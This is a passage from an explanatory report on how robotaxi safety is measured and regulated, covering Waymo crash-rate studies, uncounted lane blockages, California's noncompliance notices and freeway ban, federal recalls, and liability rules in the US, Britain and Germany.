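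These figures include crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, so they do not measure how often robotaxis were at fault. The same crash can also appear more than once if different companies report it and NHTSA cannot match their reports. Above all, companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes than its rivals may simply have a larger fleet.

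Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which makes comparisons with human drivers possible. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis. The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers.

| Analysis | Period | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
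|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, reported by Sataua | Through June 2026 | More than 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

Waymo also found 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these results are hard to interpret because Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles. Miles driven by an older version may not show how safe today's version is.

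To make the federal reports comparable with police records, Teoh and colleagues first removed duplicates from the 1,692 reports, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a human was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. In 64 of those 159, a Waymo car was driving with nobody behind the wheel.

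IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the mileage as about 50 million for Waymo and 222 billion for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crashes, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower.

By a rough calculation, chance alone could move the count of 64 by about 16 either way. The reduction would then be between 61 and 76 percent, still a large advantage for Waymo. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 4 percent higher, but it had driven too little there for this to mean much.

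Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and the three researchers knew they were reading about automated vehicles. They tried to be conservative by counting doubtful cases against the companies. IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82 percent, even though it used a different method and an earlier period. But the two analyses are not completely independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

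Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. That is a benefit if the car would otherwise have had a driver, but it does not show that the software avoided a collision. The figure for pedestrians is better evidence about the software, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

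Robotaxis have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports through December 2024, so the two deaths in the State Assembly's total apparently came later. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, and about three in Waymo's 270 million.

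These results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The IIHS study excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month and location, and that it identify the most complete report on each crash. They also want standard descriptions of damage and injuries, because companies had redacted part of nearly every narrative and all of some. Reading hundreds of narratives by hand was already slow, and it will become impractical as fleets grow.

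### Why crash data cannot measure obstruction

A company could have an excellent crash record while its cars regularly blocked ambulances. If a robotaxi stops across a lane and an ambulance waits behind it, there is no physical impact, so NHTSA's order does not require a report, even if the patient dies because of the delay. But if a car swerved around the same robotaxi and hit a lamppost, the company might have to report the crash.

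Crash data can miss other dangerous behavior too. When California restricted Waymo's freeway permit in November 2026, it cited cars that had entered a construction closure and one that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. A Waymo spokesperson told Sataua that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, none of them would appear in the federal crash data or change Waymo's 82 percent figure.

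NHTSA can investigate incidents that are not crashes, and its July letter about emergency scenes shows that it learns about some of them. But without regular reports, it cannot calculate how common they are or tell whether a software update has reduced them.

NHTSA is now planning tests of how driverless vehicles behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finalize the new requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will also identify ways to measure safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking entry. Those measures could include minutes of blocked emergency access per million miles, but only if companies have to record those minutes.

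### San Francisco's early records

San Francisco tried to measure obstruction by robotaxis before any regulator required companies to report it. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority wrote to the Public Utilities Commission to oppose Waymo's request to run a commercial service across the whole city. The letter, quoted in the California State Assembly paper, described 911 calls about automated vehicles that blocked traffic or drove erratically.

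Some of the vehicles blocked a lane for a few minutes, through many light changes, and others apparently for hours. The reports came disproportionately from downtown, intersections, and streets with bus or bike routes. Many also came from the 12 percent of the city's streets that account for more than 68 percent of its severe and fatal injury crashes. A stop in these places could do more harm than one on a quiet street, though busy streets also have more people to notice a stopped car.

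The transportation authority warned that the calls probably captured only a fraction of the stops. Most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to see them, and many witnesses would not have thought to call 911 about a stationary car. Witnesses also had to stay long enough to see that the car was stuck. The city could therefore show that unplanned stops were a problem but could not calculate how often they happened.

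The DMV knew even less, because before the new rules it learned about immobilizations only from social media and news stories. More blockages followed in August 2023, soon after the state allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service. Neither the city nor the DMV had a complete count, so they couldn't tell whether blockages were becoming more frequent per mile driven.

### The stops that still go uncounted

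California's immobilization reports fix much of this problem because a company knows where its cars are at any hour. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if the vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it. A robotaxi that blocks an intersection for eight minutes and then drives off by itself may not count, even if a fire engine was behind it the whole time.

If the 63 known retrievals were the only immobilizations during the San Francisco blackout, the new reports would leave out about 96 percent of Waymo's 1,593 stops. Some of the omitted stops were probably cars waiting in ordinary traffic, which nobody needs to report, but many were cars waiting for an answer from remote staff.

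How a stopped car gets moving again also affects whether the stop counts. The robotaxi stop on Nueces Street in Austin would probably qualify under California's definition, because a police officer had to drive the car away. The cars at Guadalupe started moving after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. If the staff only advised the driving system, those stops would not qualify, though the stops may have delayed more ambulances.

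This gives companies an incentive to delay. Suppose a car has been stuck for three minutes and an officer offers to move it. If the company accepts, it has an immobilization to report, but if it waits another five minutes and the car recovers, it may not. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a safety measure shouldn't make the slower choice look better.

A better rule would require companies to report any stop of two minutes or more in a travel lane, unless the vehicle was waiting for a signal or for the traffic ahead. They should also report any stop, however short, that blocks an emergency vehicle with its lights on. The DMV could compare a sample of the reports with dispatch records, since a car that fails to recognize an ambulance might also fail to record that it blocked one.

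The industry could object that this would produce thousands of reports about harmless pauses. Companies could list the shorter stops in a monthly data file and submit a full report only for those that affected responders. Waymo's data on the blackout show that it can already compile such a list.

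## How police and regulators sanction a vehicle that has no driver

Companies file reports on crashes and stuck vehicles, but these don't cover a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything. An officer who saw a human driver do this could write a ticket. Until July 2026, police in California could cite driverless vehicles only for parking violations, according to AutoSpies. Officers can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the DMV can restrict the company's permit. Federal recalls can correct the same fault in every car the company runs.

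### The notice of noncompliance

An officer can issue a notice after seeing a driverless vehicle apparently break the state vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the date, time and place, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged. An empty driver's seat does not prove this, because some companies allow remote driving and an officer at the roadside cannot tell whether a person elsewhere was steering.

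The officer then leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration and insurance papers, which in a Waymo are behind a front sun visor. To do this, the officer must stop the car and reach inside it. A highway patrol officer who sees a violation while slowing several lanes of traffic may not have time to do this.

The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. If the officer believed that the driving put other people at risk of injury, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Under the statute, reproduced by FindLaw, the 72 hours start when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV can set a different period. The DMV counts both deadlines from receipt, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026).

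That choice could matter a lot, because nobody may look behind the visor until the car returns to its depot. Unless the DMV treats leaving the notice in the car as receipt, an urgent notice could sit there all day before its 24 hours begin. The officer could avoid this by also reading the notice to the company's staff over the voice link.

Once the DMV has the notice, it can ask for video from the start of the traffic stop, the car's speed and acceleration, the commands its software gave to the brakes and steering, and plots of its distance from whatever it might have hit. These records are much better evidence than an officer's memory, and they could either clear the company or confirm the violation. The manufacturer may contest the notice, and the notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

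After that, no penalty or other step is required, even though the DMV announced in April that police would be able to "cite AV companies for moving violations". In the California State Assembly paper, written for a June hearing, legislative staff said it was unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do with a notice. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported a similar complaint from critics of AB 1777, who added that the law set no consequence for a company that failed to report a notice. The DMV has since addressed the second complaint in its memo, which warns that a company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

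But the DMV first has to learn of the violation. The legislative staff pointed out that police do not have to send the department a copy of the notice, and that officers have no clear way to check whether the company forwarded the original. The company that broke the rule is therefore the only party required to report it. It could deliberately throw the notice away, or lose it when someone cleans the car. Numbering the notices and having police departments send the DMV a copy of each would solve most of this at little cost.

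It is unclear how many notices officers have issued since July 1. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the cars drive well, that officers often skip the form when they see a violation, or that some notices never reached the DMV.

### Fines and records

Phil Ting, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1777, defended the notice as a source of data. He said that with enough data, the DMV could track the vehicles' safety and adjust permits when necessary, Land Line reported. On this view, the data matters more than a fine because the DMV can use it to change how a whole fleet operates.

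A simple calculation supports Ting's position. If each notice carried a $500 fine and a company received 100 notices in a year, it would owe $50,000, a trivial sum for a company with thousands of cars. A fine large enough to worry Alphabet would seem far out of proportion to one illegal U-turn.

One advantage of fines is that they do not depend on a regulator deciding to act, whereas notices can sit unread. SB 1246 will not fill this gap in 2028, because its fines do not cover ordinary traffic violations. California could keep the notices free of fines and still make them harder to ignore by requiring the DMV to publicly review any company whose violations pass a set rate.

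### Why licence points do not carry over

California already has such a threshold for human drivers. Most moving violations add one point to a driver's record, and a driver who collects four points within 12 months can lose their licence. The system is based on the assumption that repeat offenders are likely to offend again, and that taking away their licences protects everyone else.

In a robotaxi fleet, it is unclear who counts as the driver. If each car is a driver, almost no car will ever collect the four points needed for a suspension, and suspending one that does would achieve little because the rest of the fleet would keep making the same mistake with the same software. If the software is a single driver, it will lose its licence almost immediately. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the State Assembly paper. About 1,700 people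 driving 13,000 miles a year each would cover the same distance in that period, and four violations a year among that many people would be a very good record.

So the DMV needs a rate, and the choice of rate can change which company looks worse. In this invented example, Company A has a large fleet in constant use, and Company B has a small one that is parked much of the time. During the year, Company A also installs new software on its cars.

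| | Notices | Vehicles | Million miles | Notices per vehicle | Notices per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Company B | 8 | 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Company A, old software | 40 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Company A, new software | 60 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 6 |

Company A has slightly more notices per vehicle, but Company B has four times as many per mile. The per-mile comparison is fairer because a parked car cannot break traffic laws. The most urgent problem in the table is Company A's new software, though the company's respectable average of 2 obscures it. Cars running the new software receive notices at six times the rate of cars running the old, and all 1,000 of the company's cars now use it.

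Counting by software version has drawbacks too. If a new version started with a clean record, a company could erase a bad record by releasing an update. The new software might also be operating in a more difficult city, or officers might have begun watching the cars more closely. And Company B's eight notices are so few that its true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the observed rate.

A good compromise would be to compare companies by notices per mile, and to sort each company's notices by violation type and software version. The DMV could then see whether a mistake continued after the update meant to fix it. The DMV now receives the mileage it would need, but the notices do not list the software version, so it would have to get that from the company.

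### Restrictions short of a ban

Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It did this to two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, in the eight years before the rules changed. Pony.ai lost its permit after a test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

A regulator with only one severe penalty may hesitate to use it. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV left the company's permit in place and persuaded it to halve its fleet. The reduction depended on Cruise's agreement, and the pedestrian crash followed less than two months later.

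Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to impose such limits itself. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit their speed and hours, or require a person in the car. It can also ban them from certain types of road, from certain neighborhoods, or from driving in bad weather. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV may act when it has good cause to think a company's driving poses an unreasonable risk, or when a company ignores a preliminary request for information.

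These measures let the DMV match the penalty to the fault. If cars drive badly only in heavy rain, there is little reason to ban them in clear weather. But the DMV has to know all the conditions in which the fault occurs. A car that fails to detect traffic cones on a freeway may also fail to detect them on a city street, where a freeway restriction would not help.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

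The first prominent use of the new powers came in November 2026, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones over much of the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes the early incidents. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

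Waymo found two possible causes. Either the software had not recognized the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The company stopped driverless freeway trips, decided on June 8 to issue a recall and began updating its software on June 16. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

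The problem returned on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, the DMV told the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Video described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

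On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The spokesperson said the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

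The DMV acted within a week of the Highway 101 incident. It had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after the pedestrian crash, but it first had to obtain the full video. The DMV probably also moved faster against Waymo because a freeway ban is an easier decision than closing a whole service. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets.

To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter reported that the DMV had given no timeline. The department also does not seem to have published how many test miles or what maximum error rate would count as proof. It can therefore weigh whatever evidence Waymo submits, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether that evidence justifies the cars' return.

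Waymo replied that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway trips. It stressed that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that the cars had hit nothing, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". When the restriction became public on November 17, the company also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had been offering driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still tests on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

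The company's own recall papers make it hard to call these incidents "isolated". They list eight in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all after a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. The last three are especially awkward for Waymo because, as Wilkins (2026) noted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, they came after another software update on November 6 meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes.

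Without the number of freeway miles driven, no one can tell whether the cars were entering closed lanes more often per mile than in the spring. The lack of injuries also counts in Waymo's favor, but only weakly, because a single collision with a road worker at freeway speed could kill someone. The DMV was right to act before anyone was hit.

On November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, Rivers reported, and the DMV does not appear to have lifted the restriction since. None of the coverage mentions a notice of noncompliance. The DMV evidently did not need many notices to act, but in this case highway patrol officers were present on Interstate 280 and a driver's video had spread widely. Notices would be more useful when no one films the violation.

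### Texas

Texas officers can already cite a robotaxi's registered owner. The owner is normally a company, which can presumably absorb the fine as easily as the hypothetical $500 above.

Texas previously had no permit that it could take away from a driverless vehicle company. The legislature created one in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, and the state's rules for it followed in 2026. A company now needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run a commercial service without a human driver. It must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

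California and Texas can both now remove a dangerous fleet from the road, but California requires more before a fleet is deployed. The California DMV requires passenger car companies to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to start a commercial service. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. Texas relies mainly on the company's own certification, so the state's power to suspend matters more.

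Texas did not have to use that power in November, because Waymo left Austin's freeways voluntarily. California's order had no legal force in Texas, but the same software was driving in both states, and Waymo would have had difficulty explaining why a hazard in Burlingame was acceptable in Austin.

### What recalls can and cannot do

A recall can correct a mistake in every car that might repeat it, while a ticket deals with only one car's mistake. Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and fix it without charge. For ordinary cars, the manufacturer often has to write to owners and ask them to visit a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send new software to every car, so the June recall reached all 3,871 affected vehicles within two weeks.

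On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns officers directing traffic at intersections, and follows a collision described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, the car apparently failed to stay stopped. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted traffic to wait. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

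When no fix is ready, a recall can work much like one of the DMV's restrictions. Waymo's interim remedy for closed lanes is to keep driverless cars off freeways. In April, after a defect involving floods, it tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall acknowledgment from NHTSA (2026).

A recall does not guarantee that the fault is fixed, however. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars would stop for a school bus but then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By then, every affected car had the new software. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters'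 *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In both the school bus and construction zone recalls, the company identified a dangerous behavior, updated the fleet and declared the remedy complete, but the behavior continued. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because engineers cannot reproduce every arrangement of cones or buses before releasing an update. But the company judged for itself when its freeway cars were ready to return in June. In November the DMV took over that decision for California. Giving the regulator that decision is probably the most valuable thing a permit restriction adds to a recall.

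State and federal regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same fault. After the Pony.ai crash, NHTSA found that small rounding errors had shut down the driving system less than three seconds before the impact. The company had corrected its code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the fix as sufficient for the three recalled vehicles. California did not return the permit until late 2022, and then required a safety driver. NHTSA was considering whether the company had repaired a defect, while the DMV had to decide whether to trust the company on public roads without a driver.

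A recall is a mild punishment because it carries no automatic fine and sending out software costs far less than replacing parts. A Waymo spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". A recall works mainly by making the company publicly admit a defect, say when it learned of the problem and describe what it did about it. Without the June filing, outsiders would know much less about the closed lanes in Phoenix, and the DMV's claim that the problem kept recurring would be harder to check.

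## Who pays for harm: owner, operator or manufacturer

A recall can change how a whole fleet drives, but anyone already hurt by one of the cars has to claim compensation separately. With no driver to blame, they can argue that the company ran its service carelessly, that the car was defective, or that the owner is legally responsible for the harm. Britain and Germany also let victims claim from an insurer without proving that anyone was careless.

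### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the fleet operator owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused their loss. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises lawyers for injured people to concentrate on the company's conduct, such as sending cars out in unsafe conditions, supervising remote assistants badly or ignoring earlier incidents. The software need not have malfunctioned, because a company can be careless in how it uses a system that works as designed. A road worker hit in a closed freeway lane could use Waymo's recall reports to show that the company knew its cars entered such lanes.

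In a product claim, the manufacturer is strictly liable, so it must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In California, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. A car has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the intended design, for example because of a miscalibrated sensor. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn about a limitation it knew of. Mistakes in driving software will usually be design defects, since every car in the fleet runs the same code.

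Cowan considers product claims harder to prove than negligence. The victim may need engineers to study software that the company treats as a trade secret. However, since the state supreme court's 1974 decision in *Ault v. International Harvester*, California has let victims use a later repair to prove a defect, though not normally to prove negligence. A software update released after a crash could therefore help a product claim but normally not a negligence claim over the same crash.

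Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler approach, in which courts would hold the "computer driver" to the standard of a reasonable human and make the manufacturer pay when it fell short. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would need to prove only that the light was red. Victims could then afford to bring small claims, which often cost too much to pursue if they have to hire software experts. The human standard would be too lenient on a car whose laser sensors could have detected a pedestrian no human would have seen, so victims would still need product liability claims for such cases.

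A good safety record does not decide a liability claim. Waymo's finding that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers could help the company argue that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, but it would not excuse ignoring a known fault that caused a particular crash.

In today's robotaxi services, negligence and product claims are often brought against the same company. DK Law, a firm that seeks clients injured by Waymo's cars, tells them they can bring both. The difference matters more when several companies are involved, because a negligence claim tends to reach the fleet operator, while a product claim can reach the developer of the driving system, the carmaker or a parts supplier. California generally holds the companies that made and sold the same defective product jointly liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from one of them and leave that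 company to recover from the others.

### Owners and their insurance

Some American states make a car's owner pay for harm caused by someone who borrowed it. New York holds the owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving with permission. California has a similar rule but caps the owner's liability at tens of thousands of dollars per injured person. These laws assume that a human drove negligently, and it is uncertain how courts will apply them when software is driving.

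Suppose a family sends its leased driverless car to collect a child from school, and the car hits a pedestrian. The family could be liable for its own mistakes, such as skipping a required software update or sending the car out in conditions the manual prohibits. The leasing company would probably not be liable, because a 2005 federal law, the Graves Amendment, protects rental and leasing businesses from liability based only on ownership. If the family did nothing wrong, the pedestrian has to bring a product claim against the manufacturer, which may be worth doing for a severe injury but not for $20,000 in medical bills.

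Insurance does not remove this difficulty in most of the United States. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so the victim still has to prove that the customer is liable. The payout may also be small, since California's minimum policy for an ordinary car covers $30,000 for one person's injuries, compared with the $5 million that a manufacturer of driverless vehicles must be able to pay. A victim of a privately owned driverless car therefore has good reason to pursue the manufacturer even if the owner was careless.

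### Dividing a loss between two parties

Crashes often have more than one cause, and states differ on what happens when one party at fault cannot pay. In a hypothetical crash, an uninsured human driver and a robotaxi injure a pedestrian, who loses $1.2 million in medical costs and earnings. A jury values the pain and suffering at $0.8 million and finds the human driver 70 percent at fault and the robotaxi company 30 percent. The table assumes that the human driver pays nothing.

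| Rule | Company pays for economic loss | Company pays for non-economic loss | Company's total | Pedestrian goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its share | $0.36 million | $0.24 million | $0.60 million | $1.40 million |
| California's rule | $1.20 million | $0.24 million | $1.44 million | $0.56 million |
| Full joint liability | $1.20 million | $0.80 million | $2.00 million | Nothing |

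California's rule comes from Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986. The California Civil Code's *Several Liability for Non-economic Damages* limits each defendant's liability for non-economic damages to its own percentage of fault. Every party at fault remains liable for the full amount of economic damages, which are objectively verifiable losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. The company in the example can seek $0.84 million from the human driver, but it will recover nothing if the driver has no money.

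A jury can assign fault to a party that is not in court. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), a grape harvester had injured a 15-year-old farm worker. The jury put 45 percent of the fault on the employer, which the worker could not sue because the workers' compensation system protected it. The California Supreme Court held that the harvester's manufacturer did not have to pay the employer's share of the non-economic damages. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could attribute part of the fault to an unidentified hit-and-run driver.

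Under California's rule, when economic losses are large, the company's exact percentage of fault matters less than whether it is at fault at all. Even if the jury had found the company only 5 percent at fault, it would owe $1.24 million. A robotaxi company is usually easy to identify and able to pay, so plaintiffs have a strong incentive to look for some small failing. The sponsors of Proposition 51 thought this was unfair to wealthy defendants, but the alternative leaves more of the loss with an injured person who may have done nothing wrong.

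A pending San Francisco lawsuit could raise this problem. The cyclist Jenifer Hanki alleges that in February 2025 a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path in a bicycle lane, throwing her into a second Waymo that was moving into the lane. According to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*, she says the car's Safe Exit system failed to warn the passenger properly of her approach. Waymo could argue that the passenger was mostly to blame. If that is right, Waymo's share of her non-economic damages shrinks, but it could still be liable for all her economic losses if it was at all at fault.

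Noosha's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed for Hanki against Waymo and Alphabet, alleges negligence, strict product liability, intentional battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress. It will be hard to prove that the companies intended the collision. If Hanki did prove battery, she might win punitive damages, and the companies could not use Proposition 51 to reduce what they owe, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that it does not protect intentional wrongdoers.

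### Why few robotaxi cases reach a verdict

No published judgment appears to have decided whether a driverless robotaxi was defective or whether its company ran it negligently. Many passengers cannot get a jury trial because the terms they accept in the app send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

The leading decision is *Wilkins v. Cruise*, from July 2026. Gino Wilkins worked for Cruise but was riding as a customer when he was hurt in one of its cars. The app had told him that by continuing he agreed to the company's terms, which filled about 31 phone screens, with the arbitration section starting on the twelfth. A California appeals court held that this notice was clear enough and sent his claims to arbitration, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement* (2026). The court also let the related General Motors companies he had sued use the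 agreement, though they had not signed it.

Waymo's terms also require account holders to arbitrate injury claims. The terms are written to bind guests riding on someone else's account too, but Cowan thinks whether a court would enforce them against a guest would depend on facts such as whether the guest knew about the terms or was a child. A pedestrian or cyclist without an account can go to court. Two people hurt in the same crash may therefore end up in different proceedings, with one result public and the other private.

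Passengers with a human driver could arbitrate against the ride-hailing company and still sue the driver in court, as Cowan points out, but a robotaxi has no driver to sue. Arbitration can still lead to a large award. In September 2026, an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who was struck and killed after her Uber driver pulled over beside a California highway. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it was only a technology platform. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's negligence. A robotaxi company may find it harder to argue that it only provides a platform, because the driving system is its own.

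Other cases end in settlements. The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car in 2023 received between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports that Baller Alert cites. Settlements can pay victims sooner than a trial would, but they set no precedent, and later victims learn little from confidential ones about what a claim is worth. Companies also have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a verdict may make the industry look safer than it is.

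The company holds most of the evidence. Cowan advises lawyers to write immediately demanding that it preserve sensor data, video and the remote assistants' logs, and to expect it to object that much of this is secret. Courts can respond by ordering the lawyers to keep the material confidential.

### Britain pays first and argues later

Britain's insurer-first rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 amended but did not replace. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers injury or covered property damage. The victim must prove that the vehicle was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but need not prove that the software was defective or that anyone was negligent.

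After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, including the manufacturer. The difficult argument about software is then between two companies that can afford experts, and the victim keeps the money even if the insurer loses.

In the hypothetical crash, the British insurer would have to compensate the pedestrian in full because the robotaxi partly caused the crash. The insurer could then seek a contribution from the uninsured driver. The pedestrian would probably receive less than in America, where juries often award much more for pain and suffering.

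According to Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2018 Act lets the insurer limit its liability if someone made unauthorized changes to the vehicle or failed to install a required update. This limit applies to claims by the insured person. A pedestrian can still collect, and the insurer may then seek the money from the policyholder who skipped the update. So the family with the leased car would have a reason to install updates, but the person hurt by the car would still be compensated if the family had not installed them.

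The 2024 Act makes a company, called the authorized self-driving entity, answerable for how an authorized vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey. These companies answer to the regulator, while the insurer still pays the victim. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have had little chance to test how the insurance rule works for driverless cars.

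### Germany starts with the holder

German law puts the first responsibility on the vehicle's holder (*Halter*), the person or company that has use of it and bears its running costs. The holder is often the owner, but under a long lease it is usually the lessee. Under the Road Traffic Act, the holder is strictly liable for injuries and damage arising from the vehicle's operation, unless an extraordinary outside event caused them. The holder must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

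This rule is much older than automated driving, and it works for a driverless car because it never required the driver to be at fault. For harm caused by an automated driving function, the act doubles the usual limits on strict liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The €10 million limit applies to the holder's strict liability, although Singh and Singh describe it as a limit on what the manufacturer owes. A victim with a larger loss can claim the rest by proving negligence or by suing the manufacturer over a defect.

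A 2021 amendment allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas and created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take steps to keep traffic safe. The holder must make sure someone fills this role and insure that person too.

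The supervisor is closer to a remote assistant than a driver and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous maneuver may be personally liable, but the victim can claim from the holder's insurer instead. A private holder would have to arrange supervision, and few families could do that without buying it as a service.

| | Most US states | Britain | Germany |
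|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays first | The company, after a settlement or judgment | The vehicle's insurer | The holder's insurer |
| What the victim must prove | Negligence or a defect that caused the loss | That the self-driving vehicle at least partly caused the accident | That the loss arose from the vehicle's operation |
| Who may repay that party | Others at fault | Anyone legally liable to the victim | The manufacturer or others at fault |
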